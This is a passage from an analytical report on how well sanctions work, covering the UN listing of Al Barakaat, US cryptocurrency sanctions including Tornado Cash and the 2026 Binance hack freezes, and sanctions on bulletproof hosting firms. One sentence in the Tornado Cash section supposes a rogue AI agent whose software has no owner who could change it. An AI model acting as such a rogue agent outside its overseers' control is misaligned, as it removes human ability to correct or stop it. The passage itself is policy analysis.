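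The Brown Daily Herald's *Watson panel evaluates U.N. sanctions* (2013) reports that the governments of Canada, Switzerland and the United Kingdom largely paid for the project. These governments use sanctions and might prefer to hear that sanctions work, though the reported success rate for coercion is low. The Consortium also found that arms embargoes were ineffective on their own and that restrictions on commodities seemed highly effective.

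Success rates for each aim do not count harm to other people. *How Targeted Sanctions Can Make Human Rights Worse* used the Consortium's data on Africa from 1992 to 2008 and found that sanctions on particular leaders were followed by about as much damage to human rights as sanctions on whole countries. Most of the Consortium's cases concern civil wars and governments rather than terrorist groups, so its averages are a limited guide to al-Qaeda.

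### Al Barakaat

Ahmed Nur Ali Jumale founded Al Barakaat in 1985. By September 2001 the company had more than 180 offices in 40 countries, mainly to send money to Somalia, which had no banking system after its government collapsed in about 1991. A Somali in Minneapolis would hand cash in at a local office, which sent the amount and the names of the sender and recipient to an office in Somalia that paid the recipient. From time to time the American office wired the cash it had collected to Al Barakaat's accounts at a bank in Dubai. The company was the largest money transfer business in Somalia, and the UN used it to pay for relief work.

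From 1996 an American bank reported these transfers to the authorities as suspicious, because large cash deposits were sent to a single foreign account the next day. There were eventually hundreds of reports, but they could not show who ultimately received the money, and the FBI closed its first investigation in 1998 without finding a crime. Meanwhile, informants told intelligence agencies that bin Laden had given Jumale $1 million to start the business and was his silent partner. Others said that Al Barakaat passed money, and perhaps weapons, to Al-Itihaad Al-Islamiya (AIAI), a Somali Islamist group with reported links to bin Laden. A US embassy that forwarded some of the claims warned that the sources might be spreading rumours about business rivals.

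The US Treasury's sanctions office began work on a listing about two weeks after the attacks, and Treasury officials gave preliminary approval based on a one-page memo. The White House and the Treasury wanted a major new listing every four weeks to show other governments that the United States was serious. FBI field offices and naval intelligence asked for 60 or 90 days to finish their own inquiries, and the Treasury's analysts also wanted more time, but their managers refused. The analysts later learned that they had received only about half of the relevant intelligence. Once they had linked the parent company to terrorism, they could list every branch that appeared in a commercial directory or on a list seized by Norwegian police, without evidence against each one.

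On 7 November 2001 federal agents entered eight Al Barakaat offices in five American cities. The United Arab Emirates raided four more and seized about $1 million. The American actions froze about $1.1 million and, by the Treasury's estimate, disrupted $65 million a year in remittances. President Bush called Jumale a friend and supporter of bin Laden. Treasury Secretary Paul O'Neill called the company's offices "the quartermasters of terror" and later estimated that terrorists took $25 million a year from the network.

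Customers felt this first. Abdullahi Farah ran one of the Minneapolis offices and earned about $1,200 a month from it. The government froze $298,000 in his accounts, nearly all of it presumably money that Somali immigrants had given him to send home, and many of them did not believe his explanation. Garad Nor, another remitter and a US citizen, was listed by name. For five months nobody in the United States could legally sell him food or pay him wages, until the Treasury licensed him to receive enough to live on. The UN estimated that the freeze halved remittances to Somalia. Measuring success by the amount of money frozen would have meant counting the money of Farah's customers as part of that success.

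The Emirates then gave American investigators rare access to the company's bank records. On a second visit, in March 2002, the investigators went through some two million pages and interviewed 23 people. Jumale answered questions for ten hours in the first of his two interviews. The FBI agent in charge reported no direct evidence of any real link between Al Barakaat and terrorism. The investigators could not confirm that bin Laden had invested in the company. They also found that it made about $700,000 a year in profit, so terrorists could not have been taking $25 million out of its profits.

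The Treasury's analysts rejected this conclusion. They argued that the FBI had misunderstood the case and ignored some of the intelligence, and that many documents still awaited translation or analysis. The investigators had also found that two charities made unusually large deposits into an account that Jumale controlled on behalf of a Kuwaiti charity official, and that the money then left in cash. Jumale said it was for projects such as building a mosque in Somalia, which could have been true but which nobody could check. However, the 9/11 Commission's staff learned that an intelligence agency had dropped the sources for much of the reporting on al-Qaeda because it feared the sources had made it up. On this evidence the listing looks like a mistake, although the investigators had not audited every record.

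Even if the allegations had been true, the closure might not have achieved much, because it displaced both the customer, AIAI, and the supplier, Al Barakaat. The CIA had expected AIAI to move to other financial institutions and to lose money only for a while. Early reports described the group as short of funds, but it soon found other ways to raise and move money. Al Barakaat moved to new premises in Dubai and Somalia under another name. The Commission's staff found no evidence that closing the network had hurt al-Qaeda financially.

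The case also led to the first rules for getting off the lists. In January 2002, three Swedish citizens whom the UN had listed with the company asked to be removed, but neither the UN nor the Treasury had a procedure for it. Sweden wanted the Security Council to require criminal-court evidence for every name. The United States lobbied hard against this, since it had proposed all the UN's listings up to then and might have lost most of them. It offered instead to delist people who swore that they had cut their ties to the listed organisation. Officials told the analysts to produce evidence that each individual had helped to fund terrorism, but the analysts had none. On 27 August 2002 the Treasury delisted the company's American remitters in Minneapolis and Columbus and two of the three Swedes. Farah and Nor got their money back. Prosecutors in Minneapolis charged nobody in the company and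 only one customer, for minor welfare fraud. In Boston, a federal court convicted Mohamed Hussein of Barakaat North America in 2002 of running a money-transfer business without a licence, an offence that required no link to terrorism.

Jumale waited much longer. Al Barakaat's Swedish foundation won its case alongside Kadi's in 2008, but the Committee did not remove Jumale and a group of his companies from its list until February 2012, after a petition to the Ombudsperson. The same month, the UN's separate committee for Somalia listed him as a suspected financier of al-Shabaab, a Somali group allied with al-Qaeda. The Somalia committee removed him in March 2014.

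### Banks that drop whole groups of customers

Al Barakaat's accounts closed because governments ordered it. Banks have closed the accounts of many other money-transfer companies after deciding that they were not worth the risk, a practice often called de-risking. Suppose a money-transfer company's account earns a bank $10,000 a year, but has a one in 5,000 chance of carrying a terrorist's payment that costs the bank a $100 million fine. The expected loss is $20,000, twice what the account earns. A bank facing these (invented) figures would close all such accounts, although 4,999 out of 5,000 would have caused no trouble. Checking each company's customers might lower the risk, but could easily cost more than the $10,000.

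Dahabshiil was one of Al Barakaat's competitors in Minneapolis before 2001. In 2013 Barclays decided to close the accounts of Dahabshiil and many other remitters, even though Dahabshiil was not on the UN's list. Dahabshiil won a temporary injunction in a London court, and the two sides later agreed on a period for it to find other banks.

Governments also rely on banks' caution. Wachtel notes that banks often cut ties with countries that the Financial Action Task Force puts on its "grey list" for weak controls. In his view, the threat of grey-listing has influenced governments more than any obligation in the UN's counter-terrorism resolutions. It is therefore hard to make banks afraid enough to enforce the rules where the Security Council can't without also making them cut off Somali families.

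Aid organisations face a similar problem, because they may have to deal with a listed group to work in its territory. Al-Shabaab taxes outside groups that do business in the areas it controls. It formally joined al-Qaeda in 2012, but the Committee had not listed it by March 2022, mainly because governments and charities feared that listing it would stop aid. They also doubted that listing would help much, since al-Shabaab rarely used banks. The UN instead sanctioned al-Shabaab under its Somalia sanctions regime, which allowed aid to continue even if some of the money went to the group as tax.

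In December 2022 the Security Council's resolution 2664 added a similar exemption to all UN asset freezes. The UN, aid organisations that take part in its relief plans, and their contractors may provide money, goods and services needed for humanitarian work, even if a listed party benefits. The Council first applied the exemption to the 1267 regime for two years, then extended it indefinitely in December 2024. It protects a charity that pays a toll at a checkpoint and the bank that handles the payment. But it gives banks no reason to take on a customer that earns them little and might still attract an investigation. It also doesn't cover ordinary family remittances, which were most of Al Barakaat's business.

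### How timely was the listing of Sami Jasim al-Jaburi?

A freeze is most useful while the listed person is still handling money. On 26 March 2026 the Committee listed Sami Jasim Muhammad Jaata al-Jaburi, an Iraqi born in 1974 whose roles in ISIL made him an obvious target for financial sanctions. According to a UN press release (2026), he had overseen the group's finances and revenue sources, had been involved in smuggling oil products, and had belonged to the Delegated Committee, which makes the group's decisions.

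But Iraq's prime minister had announced al-Jaburi's capture on 11 October 2021, nearly four and a half years before the UN obliged every state to freeze his assets. The United States had put him on its list in September 2015, when ISIL still held Mosul and sold oil. When the UN acted, he was in no position to run ISIL's finances, and the group had lost its last territory in Iraq and Syria seven years earlier.

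The UN's entry also lists a second identity for him, Mustafa Adnan al-Aziz, with a Syrian identity card and a Turkish residency card issued in January 2019. Even with an earlier listing, a bank clerk checking the name al-Jaburi would not have found him under that identity. A listing in 2015 could still have warned oil buyers and money changers who knew him, and might have led someone to connect the two identities sooner.

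The Committee may have had reasons to list him in 2026. The freeze covers anything he hid abroad and would apply if he were released, and the listing puts his role on the public record. These benefits are smaller than interrupting ISIL's income in 2015 would have been. Politics may explain part of the delay. Wachtel reports that countries with many terrorist attacks, including Iraq, have been reluctant to propose names. Some fear reprisals against their officials, and others see the list as a Western project.

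One late listing does not prove that the Committee is usually late, but names have also tended to stay on the list too long. In 2004 the Monitoring Team warned that the list was losing credibility and operational value and needed updating. When the Committee reviewed all 488 names after 2008, it kept 443 and removed 45. Despite that review, the courier Hassan Ghul later remained on the list for thirteen years after his reported death.

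### The two groups in 2026

The Monitoring Team's latest report covers mid-December 2025 to 9 June 2026. According to Chu Hai College's summary, *The UN Thirty-eighth Report of the Analytical Support and Sanctions Monitoring Team*, it found ISIL "at a lower ebb" and al-Qaeda's senior leaders still marginalised, and it was unclear how able they were to organise attacks abroad. The overall threat was broadly stable but had grown in the Sahel and South Asia. Africa had become the main battlefield for both groups, according to *UN report* (2026) from FDD, a Washington think tank. Edmund Fitton-Brown, a former coordinator of the Monitoring Team who now works at FDD, disputes part of the team's assessment of al-Qaeda. On 5 August, as the Security Council met to discuss ISIL, *ISIS remains serious threat despite years of global counterterrorism, UN warns* (Massoud, 2026) quoted an official who said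 the group "remains resilient" despite the disruption of its leadership.

Little of the decline at the top can be credited to listing. The UN's experts attribute ISIL's weakness to sustained counter-terrorism pressure and the loss of leaders, including its deputy leader, Abu Bakr al-Mainuki, who died in May 2026. Al-Qaeda's worst setback came much earlier. The Monitoring Team wrote in 2004 that al-Qaeda's ability to direct a global campaign had fallen considerably once the Taliban lost power and al-Qaeda's leaders had to scatter. War ended the group's haven in a few months, after two years of sanctions on the Taliban had failed to do so. In the same report, the team concluded that the sanctions had "achieved less than was hoped", partly because they were designed for circumstances that no longer existed. UN News' *UN team says sanctions against terror groups need strengthening* (2005) reported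 that the team saw the measures as the basis of an effective regime, but one that had still not reached its full potential.

ISIL's history suggests the same. The Committee had already listed the group under its earlier name, Al-Qaida in Iraq, when it seized territory that at its peak was the size of Britain. ISIL sold oil and taxed people there, and freezing bank accounts affected little of that income. A US-led coalition and local forces then took the land back. The sanctions may have slowed ISIL's growth, and the Council's measures against its oil trade may have lowered the price it got, but its rise and fall followed the fighting much more closely than the listing.

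Listing's most plausible effect was to change how the groups handle money. Wachtel writes that would-be terrorists now avoid traditional financial channels, as one would expect if banks screen for listed names. Listing probably makes large transfers slower and more expensive, and it has also pushed some of the money into other channels. Insight Threat Intelligence's *Innovation at the Margins, but Continuity at the Core*, a review of the Monitoring Team's February 2026 report, notes that the Allied Democratic Forces, an ISIL affiliate in central Africa, reportedly use satellite internet to convert cryptocurrency.

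## 2018–2026: Sanctions and freezes on cryptocurrency services

Al Barakaat wired its customers' cash through banks, so governments could freeze it there. Cryptocurrency can move directly from one person to another without a bank, because many independent computers record the payments on a shared public record called a blockchain. To stop such a payment, a government has to find somebody else who can refuse it. The United States has led these efforts through its national sanctions list, with very uneven results. A Russian exchange stayed in business for almost three years after the US listed it, while the issuers of two dollar-backed tokens froze over $2 billion of stolen money within about an hour. The outcome depended mainly on whether someone could refuse the payment and would lose something by allowing it.

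### From bank accounts to blockchain addresses

Cryptocurrency users keep their coins in wallets. A wallet has a public address, which works like an account number, and a private key, which works like a password. The blockchain shows which address paid which, but not who owns them. In November 2018 the US Treasury's sanctions office, the Office of Foreign Assets Control (OFAC), put bitcoin addresses on its list for the first time. They belonged to two Iranians whom it accused of helping hackers exchange ransom money. In September 2021 it listed a whole exchange, a business that swaps cryptocurrency for ordinary money or other coins. The exchange, Suex, operated from Russia, and OFAC accused it of handling ransom payments.

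The legal power for these listings comes from a 1977 act. As the Fifth Circuit's *Van Loon v. TREA* (2024) explains, the act lets the president declare an emergency over a threat from abroad and then block "any property" in which a foreign country or one of its nationals has an interest. In 2015 President Obama used the act against hackers and anyone who "materially assisted" them with money, goods, services or technology, so OFAC can list both.

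An American listing directly binds only those under American law, but foreign banks that knowingly provide significant services to a listed party may lose their accounts at American banks. That is a serious threat to a bank in Dubai, but much less of one to an exchange that has no American customers and is already listed itself.

The United States also kept pressing Russia, which sheltered many of these businesses. In March 2024 OFAC listed 13 firms and two people. According to the U.S. Treasury (2024), the firms had built or run blockchain services for Russia's financial sector or enabled cryptocurrency payments in it. That September OFAC listed another exchange and an individual, who it said had moved hundreds of millions of dollars for cybercriminals. In its announcement, the Treasury complained that Russia "continues to offer safe harbor" to such people. ABC News' *Cryptocurrency exchange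 network accused of helping Russia hit with sanctions* quotes a State Department spokesman who again called on Russia to stop cybercriminals from operating freely on its territory. Russia was already under heavy sanctions over Ukraine, so the United States had little left to threaten it with. The exchanges were easier to act against, but the Garantex case shows that a listing can have little effect on a company that a haven government protects.

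### Garantex before and after the seizure

OFAC listed the exchange Garantex in April 2022. Arete's *US Sanctions Grinex Crypto Exchange* describes it as based in Estonia, though it mainly served Russia. OFAC later said Garantex had processed over $100 million in transactions for ransomware gangs and other criminals since 2019, according to Mayer Brown's *Russia Ukraine Sanctions Update* (2025).

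Garantex could have refused these customers, since its staff were able to close accounts. But it would have lost business, and after the United States listed it in April 2022, it had little to gain by behaving well. The listing couldn't close Garantex, which kept trading until March 2025, but it may have reduced its turnover by scaring off exchanges and customers elsewhere.

On 6 March 2025 American, German and Finnish authorities seized Garantex's web domain and froze more than $26 million in cryptocurrency under its control, as Willkie (2025) reports. The next day the US Justice Department unsealed indictments accusing two executives, Mira Serda and Aleksej Besciokov, of running a money-laundering operation worth billions of dollars. India reportedly arrested Besciokov soon afterwards. Unlike the listing, these measures did not depend on Garantex's cooperation or on its customers' fear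 of American law.

The seizure interrupted Garantex's business only briefly. Arete says that Garantex employees created a new exchange, Grinex, to get around the sanctions, and Garantex reportedly moved its customers and funds there. Al Barakaat had similarly reopened under another name. OFAC listed Grinex on 14 August 2025, five months after the seizure. It also listed Garantex again, along with three of its executives and six associated companies in Russia and Kyrgyzstan.

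Six days later the United Kingdom added Grinex, four other companies and three people to its own list. Mayer Brown (2025) says the British government wanted to stop Russia from using Kyrgyz financial systems and cryptocurrency networks to avoid sanctions. One of the companies was a Kyrgyz bank, the Capital Bank of Central Asia. Listing a bank is more promising than listing another company like Grinex, because a bank needs banks abroad to deal with it. The listing could also deter other Kyrgyz banks, which still had foreign business to protect.

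The seizure did more immediate damage than the 2022 listing. But it came on top of the listing, and the authorities combined it with arrests and frozen funds, so we can't tell from this comparison what each measure would have achieved alone. The move to Grinex also suggests that seizing a company's website and some of its money only delays its business if its staff stay free and its customers still want the service.

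### Tornado Cash, a program nobody can switch off

OFAC listed Tornado Cash, a service whose central part had no operator. Tornado Cash is a mixer, which pools cryptocurrency from many people to hide whose money is whose. It runs on Ethereum, a blockchain that has its own currency, ether, and can run small programs called smart contracts.

A user pays a fixed amount, such as 100 ether, into a pool that accepts only that amount, and receives a key for later withdrawing the same amount to a different address. If 1,000 people have each paid in once, an outsider who knows nothing else has a one in 1,000 chance of guessing who made a particular withdrawal, but if only one person has paid in, the outsider can be certain who it was.

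At first the developers could change these programs, but in 2020 they permanently gave up that power in a ceremony with more than 1,100 participants. Since then nobody has been able to alter, remove or control at least twenty of the smart contracts, including the pools. Token holders can still vote on some optional features.

On 8 August 2022 OFAC listed Tornado Cash, saying that criminals had used it to launder more than $7 billion since 2019. These criminals included the Lazarus Group, North Korean hackers already on the list. OFAC named the project's website, 37 smart contracts and a donation address. Three months later it replaced the listing with one that covered 53 Ethereum addresses.

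The listing greatly reduced the use of Tornado Cash. *Regulating Decentralized Systems* (Brownworth, Durfee and colleagues, 2024), a Federal Reserve Bank of New York study, used blockchain records from January 2020 to December 2023 to compare weekly activity before and after the announcement. Average weekly transactions fell by 72 per cent.

| Weekly average | Before the listing | After the listing | Fall |
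|---|---|---|---|
| Deposits | 1,184 | 307 | 74% |
| Withdrawals | 1,093 | 341 | 69% |
| New addresses making deposits | 297 | 70 | 76% |
| New addresses making withdrawals | 439 | 163 | 63% |

The study had no unlisted pools for comparison, because OFAC listed all the pools at once. A general slump in cryptocurrency could therefore explain some of the fall. But activity dropped immediately, and the project's token, which had peaked the day before the announcement, lost 60 per cent of its value within days. This suggests that the listing was the main cause.

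The balances in the pools held up better than the number of transactions. People withdrew large sums in the first weeks, but the balances gradually recovered. In every pool except the largest, the average balance was higher after the listing than before it, which Brownworth and colleagues take as a sign that Tornado Cash still worked as a privacy tool. This comparison probably overstates the recovery, because the earlier average goes back to January 2020, when Tornado Cash was new and its pools were still filling, and because withdrawals slightly outnumbered deposits after the listing. Some of the money in the pools must have been there since before August 2022.

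The listing couldn't stop the program itself, but it could change how people supported and used it. Tornado Cash's main websites went offline, which made the pools harder to use, and some large exchanges blocked payments involving the listed addresses. Law-abiding Americans also had a strong reason to stop using it. One had used Tornado Cash to donate to Ukraine without revealing himself to Russian hackers, and after the listing a similar payment could have broken the law. The Lazarus Group had much less to lose by continuing to use it, because it was already under sanctions.

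This could mean that the listing mostly deterred lawful users. A mixer hides criminals among its other users, so when lawful users leave, it also becomes less useful to the criminals who remain. The study can't distinguish lawful users from criminals, so it doesn't show how much harder money laundering became.

### The companies that process the payments

A Tornado Cash payment also needs somebody to add it to the Ethereum blockchain. Firms called builders gather transactions into blocks, and other participants, called proposers, take turns choosing a block to add. Twelve builders produced about 79 per cent of the blocks in the study. If all the large builders had refused Tornado Cash transactions, its users would have had much more trouble getting their payments through.

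At first most of them did not refuse. The share of blocks containing Tornado Cash transactions rose between September 2022 and December 2023. Earlier research had found that the sanctions delayed these transactions by only seconds. It was unclear whether processing a payment counted as dealing with Tornado Cash, and six users had sued the Treasury, arguing that it had no authority to list the program.

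On 17 August 2023 a federal judge in Texas ruled for the Treasury, and within weeks several large builders stopped including Tornado Cash transactions. They could have refused these transactions earlier, but the ruling made it more likely that they would be penalized for including them.

Their refusal did not stop the payments, because other builders kept accepting them. The overall share of blocks with Tornado Cash transactions fell, but the drop was of borderline statistical significance. It was steep and clear only when the researchers excluded Titan Builder and Faith Builder. By the end of 2023, Titan was building nearly all the large builders' blocks with Tornado Cash transactions, although it had produced only about a tenth of all Ethereum blocks since starting that February. This shift left Tornado Cash's users with few alternatives. If Titan had also refused, they would have had to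 rely on many much smaller builders.

Proposers responded differently. The two largest, with 40 per cent of all blocks between them, went on accepting blocks with Tornado Cash transactions, while some others never accepted any. Proposers can't see what is in a block before they choose it, but they know who built it, so those who want to avoid Tornado Cash can choose builders who exclude it. *How Censorship Resistant Are Decentralized Systems?* (2025), a follow-up from the New York Fed's Liberty Street Economics, notes that users, builders and proposers can each affect how well a blockchain resists censorship.

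Brownworth and colleagues also checked whether money explained the refusal to cooperate. Blocks with Tornado Cash transactions carried lower fees than other blocks, so the researchers concluded that builders and proposers included the transactions for philosophical reasons. Some may have, but others may have believed that the law did not require them to filter anything, or have been outside American jurisdiction. The blockchain records do not show participants' nationalities, so the researchers could not tell who was breaking US law.

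### Why the court said the code was not property

The six users appealed, and on 26 November 2024 three judges of the Fifth Circuit, a federal appeals court, unanimously ruled for them. The 1977 act lets the government block "property", which the judges held to mean something a person can own. An owner can normally keep others from using what he owns, but nobody could keep anyone from using the Tornado Cash pools. The court therefore held that the pools were not property and that OFAC could not block them.

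The Treasury replied that its regulations define property to include contracts and services "of any nature". The appeals court said that even under this definition, property must be something that can be owned, and that the pools were neither contracts nor services. A contract needs two parties, and no one was on the other side of the program to agree to one. The lower court had compared the pools to a vending machine, which makes a standing offer to whoever puts in money. The appeals court answered that a vending machine's owner can restock, move or unplug it, whereas nobody could shut down the pools. It held that a service involves human effort, and that the code was only a tool people use to perform one.

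The judges accepted that their ruling had "real-world downsides", because it put some technology that criminals use beyond the reach of sanctions. They thought updating the law was Congress's job. They also pointed out that the listing had not stopped the North Korean hackers from withdrawing their money. They were right, but the listing was still useful because it cut the mixer's traffic by 72 per cent.

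The decision covered only programs that nobody can change. Tornado Cash also had smart contracts that its developers could still control, including a register of the middlemen who helped users with withdrawals, and the court did not rule that OFAC lacked power over those. It also left open whether OFAC could list Tornado Cash as an organisation. Reed Smith's *The Fifth Circuit Limits OFAC's Ability to Sanction Crypto Transactions* says that the ruling left the Justice Department's ability to prosecute the people behind such programs largely intact. The United States had already indicted two of the developers, and Dutch authorities had arrested a third. The threat of prison could not make these men stop the pools, because they had lacked the power to do so since 2020, but prosecution can still discourage other developers from giving up control of their programs.

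OFAC removed Tornado Cash from its list on 21 March 2025. Steptoe's *Weekly Sanctions Update* (2025) reports that the Treasury cited "novel legal and policy issues" in applying financial sanctions to new technology. Under OFAC's notice, one individual's property remained blocked. In a court filing, the U.S. Treasury (2025) argued that the delisting had made the users' case moot. Paul Hastings' *A Whirlwind of Change* recounts the users' objection that OFAC could not avoid a judgment by delisting Tornado Cash. The district court ruled for the users in April and barred the Treasury from enforcing the listing.

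A rogue AI agent's software might also have no owner who could change it. But it would run on computers that somebody owns and can unplug, so the court's reasoning about the pools would not protect those owners.

### Token issuers that can freeze a balance

Much cryptocurrency consists of dollar-backed tokens, usually called stablecoins. A company issues each token for a dollar and promises to buy it back for the same amount. The two largest are USDT, from Tether, and USDC, from Circle. The issuer controls a blacklist in the smart contract that records who owns the tokens. Once the issuer blacklists an address, the tokens there can no longer move, although any bitcoin or ether in the same wallet still can.

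Issuers also depend on a financial system that American authorities can shut them out of. Circle is an American company whose shares trade in New York, and Tether keeps much of its reserves in US government debt. Freezing tokens costs them little by comparison, since they still hold the dollars that back those tokens. The US GENIUS Act of July 2025 also requires licensed stablecoin issuers to have the technical ability to freeze tokens and to obey lawful orders to do so. The act's rules take effect by January 2027 at the latest.

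The largest test so far came on 29 October 2026, when hackers stole about $6.4 billion from the cryptocurrency exchange Binance. Two blockchain analytics firms linked the theft to a North Korean group, according to *Binance's $6.36bn Hack* (Novaknown, 2026). The thieves took most of the money in about 20 minutes. Tether froze 971 million USDT 37 minutes after the main sweep, and Circle froze 823 million USDC three minutes later. *How Binance, Tether and Circle froze $2.3 billion in an hour* (Chowdhary, 2026) reports that Tether and Circle had frozen more than $2.3 billion within an hour of the alarm.

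That is more than twenty times what states froze worldwide in the first six months after 11 September 2001. It also happened far faster than any sanctions committee could have acted. The Security Council's Committee gives its members days to object to a new name, and in that time the thieves could have exchanged every token.

Even so, 37 minutes was too slow to catch everything. Blockchain payments settle within minutes, so a thief who moves first can swap tokens for coins that have no issuer to freeze them. The hackers also took large amounts of those coins. According to Novaknown, they still held more than 420,000 ether and 18,270 bitcoin two days later, worth about $2.4 billion in all.

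Smaller participants froze some of the rest. *Tether and Circle Froze $2.3 Billion in Hours After the Binance Hack* (Daodu, 2026) says that Ripple froze about $40 million of its own dollar token and World Liberty Financial froze $27 million of its own. Arbitrum, a network that people use to make Ethereum transactions more cheaply, has a Security Council, a small group that can make emergency changes to the network. The council froze 8,425 ether, worth about $19 million. No company issues ether, but the council could still stop it from moving on Arbitrum. Whether anyone can freeze a coin therefore depends on where it is held as well as what kind of coin it is.

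Radar Digital's *Binance* (2026) reports that the analytics company Elliptic counted $2.85 billion frozen out of $6.43 billion stolen, or 44 per cent, while Binance put the frozen total at about $3 billion. Elliptic traced the money through 12,000 wallets and found no evidence that AI agents had made any decisions about moving it.

Freezing the tokens does not return them to Binance. In late November, Radar Digital's *Binance hack* (2026) said that Binance had not confirmed how much it had recovered. Binance said it would cover its customers' losses itself.

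A fast freeze can also affect the wrong person. Daodu warns that an issuer can blacklist an innocent holder who received stolen tokens in a private trade. Suppose someone sells a car for $20,000 in USDT, and the tokens turn out to come from the theft. The seller has given up the car and may not be able to spend the money. A wallet address doesn't show whether its owner is the thief, an accomplice or the person who sold the car. If issuers waited to find out, they would make fewer mistakes, but thieves would keep more of the stolen money.

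The thieves still could not use the money they kept as easily as cash. *Elliptic Traces $175 Million in Binance Theft Into Bitcoin (BTC)* (EconoTimes, 2026) reports that on 7 November, nine days after the theft, Elliptic found that the thieves had not moved the bitcoin they stole or most of their ether. They had converted about $175 million of other stolen assets into bitcoin. By 22 November they had sent $149 million in bitcoin through transactions that mix several people's coins, but another $2.35 billion was still in wallets that investigators had linked to the attack. Anyone can see those wallets, and an exchange that wants to keep its banks and its licence has good reason to refuse the coins. The thieves therefore need an exchange that will accept them anyway. Garantex had been willing to serve such customers, and Russia had let it operate.

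## 2025–2026: Sanctions on hosting companies that serve criminals

Ransomware gangs, which lock a victim's files and demand payment, need servers as well as a way to cash out. Bulletproof hosting companies knowingly rent servers to criminals and ignore the complaints from victims and police that would lead an ordinary host to close the account. In the National Crime Agency's *Prolific bulletproof hosting service sanctioned by the UK and allies*, a British police official called this a digital "safe haven". In 2025 the United States, the United Kingdom, Australia and the EU between them sanctioned four such hosts: Zservers, Stark Industries, Aeza and Media Land. Stark and Aeza were soon working under other names.

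Governments targeted the hosts partly because Russia sheltered the gangs, as it did some cryptocurrency exchanges. Bruce (2025) complained about Russia sheltering the gangs in *Sanctioning Key Infrastructure Enabling Russia-Based Ransomware Attacks*, written for the US State Department. One host may serve dozens of gangs, so closing it can disrupt all of them for a while. The hosts' machines are also often outside Russia, where police in other countries can reach them.

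The Record's *US, allies sanction Russian bulletproof hosting services for ransomware support* explains that American officials hope to push criminals towards legitimate hosts that respond to complaints. A Dutch case from June 2026 suggests why they want this. The Dutch National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC, 2026) reported that 200 servers in the Netherlands were controlling at least 17 million infected devices. Once the police became involved, the company hosting the servers took the network offline itself.

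A hosting company also has suppliers. An upstream network carries the company's traffic to the rest of the internet, and an address registry, which in Europe is RIPE NCC, records which organisation holds which internet addresses.

### Zservers: a listing and a raid in two days

On 11 February 2025 the United States, the United Kingdom and Australia sanctioned Zservers, a Russia-based hosting company. The US also sanctioned two of the company's administrators. According to Willkie's *United States, United Kingdom and Australia impose joint sanctions on Russia-based ransomware* (2025), Zservers had leased internet addresses to affiliates of the ransomware group LockBit. The Associated Press (2025) reported that LockBit's attacks had extracted more than $120 million from thousands of victims.

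The next day Dutch police raided a data centre in Amsterdam and seized 127 servers that Zservers had been using, according to The Record's *Dutch police say they took down 127 servers used by sanctioned hosting*. CyberInsider says this was the first time the Dutch authorities had physically shut down such a host.

The police had been investigating for more than a year, according to a statement quoted in Security Affairs' *Dutch Police shut down bulletproof hosting provider Zservers and seized 127 servers*, so the listing did not prompt the raid. The raid removed machines at once, while the listing made it illegal for American, British and Australian companies to sell the owners new ones. The number of servers seized doesn't show how much crime stopped or how quickly the gangs rented machines elsewhere.

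### Stark Industries: twelve days' warning

The EU sanctioned Stark Industries on 20 May 2025, along with its Moldovan owner, Ivan Neculiti, and his brother Iurie, its chief executive. The brothers had registered the company in Britain two weeks before Russia invaded Ukraine. It became a major source of attacks that flood websites with traffic until they fail, according to *One Step Ahead* (2025), a report by Recorded Future, which sells intelligence on cyber threats.

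The EU does not have to warn people before first freezing their assets. In this case, though, an EU document leaked, and RFE/RL's Moldovan service reported twelve days before the freeze that the brothers were on the proposed list.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 13 April 2025 | Most of Stark's Russian address blocks pass to a Moscow company, UFO Hosting |
| 8 May | RFE/RL reports the planned listing |
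| 16 May | Stark's main network is registered to a new Moldovan company, PQ Hosting Plus |
| 20 May | The EU lists Stark and the brothers |
| 29 May | Stark's parent company, PQ.Hosting, announces that it is now THE.Hosting, run by a Dutch company, WorkTitans |
| 24 June | WorkTitans has its own network |

These dates come from Recorded Future. In September 2025, the security news site KrebsOnSecurity instead wrote that Stark had become THE.Hosting just before the listing, but dated the change to 24 June, five weeks after it. The site was summarising Recorded Future's report and seems to have merged the move to the Moldovan company before the listing with the move to the Dutch one afterwards. Webhosting.today (2026) also dates the first move to 16 May and the second to 29 May.

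KrebsOnSecurity also wrote that the EU had listed PQ Hosting. But according to Recorded Future, the EU mentioned PQ.Hosting several times in its reasons without listing it, which may have been a critical gap.

The Russian address blocks were moved 25 days before the press leak, so the leak can't have caused that move. Recorded Future infers that Stark probably expected sanctions by April. If the document had stayed secret, Stark might therefore still have made the change, but more hurriedly.

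### What one company's sensors recorded

The security company ELLIO runs decoy machines that record attempts to break into them. Its *Sanctioned, Seized, Still Scanning* seems to be the only public study to measure one of these networks through both a sanctions listing and a raid.

The decoys recorded no lull in scanning after the EU's listing. Stark's original network kept scanning for vulnerable machines all summer, and on 30 August 2025 more than 7,300 of its addresses probed the decoys in a single day. Within weeks, the network went quiet. WorkTitans' network first appeared on 5 August, and in November and December it made over two million scanning sessions a month.

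On 18 May 2026, almost a year after the listing, Dutch financial investigators seized more than 800 servers. They also arrested Youssef Zinad and Andrey Nesterenko, who runs the Dutch internet provider MIRhosting. According to KrebsOnSecurity (2026), the two men controlled WorkTitans. The investigators suspect them of breaching the Dutch Sanctions Act of 1977 by making economic resources available to parties on the EU's list (Willkie's *Dutch authorities arrest two men suspected of violating Russia sanctions* (2026)).

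The scanning continued at a normal rate for the network. ELLIO counted about 20 attacking addresses on the day of the raid, 28 the next day and 32 the day after. But by 26 May, about a third of the address ranges that ELLIO had seen the network use in the previous 90 days had disappeared from the internet, and none had reappeared on another network.

The raid on 800 servers made no difference to the daily count, perhaps because the machines doing the scanning were in other countries. Recorded Future's August 2025 list of the network's address blocks places them in Latvia, Portugal, and Bosnia and Herzegovina, although such locations are not always accurate. ELLIO's figures also cover only scanning, and the company warns that the people scanning may not be the customers who attacked websites or spread disinformation. THE.Hosting told customers that their data could not be recovered, so anyone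 who kept attack tools on a seized server may have lost them.

Nesterenko denies supporting cybercrime or evading sanctions. MIRhosting later published a review of its traffic for October and November 2025, when pro-Russian hackers attacked Danish government websites. The review found 4,468 apparent flooding attacks, all aimed at addresses on the company's network and none leaving it, as The Next Web's *Dutch police seized 800 servers used by Russian hackers to attack Europe* (2026) reports. The criminal investigation was still open in June 2026.

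### Aeza and Hypercore: 141 days

On 1 July 2025 the United States sanctioned Aeza Group, a hosting company based in St Petersburg, along with two Russian subsidiaries, a British front company and four of its leaders. Aeza's customers included a ransomware group, sellers of password-stealing programs and BlackSprut, a Russian online drug market, according to the U.S. Treasury's *Treasury Sanctions Global Bulletproof Hosting Service Enabling Cybercriminals and Technology Theft*.

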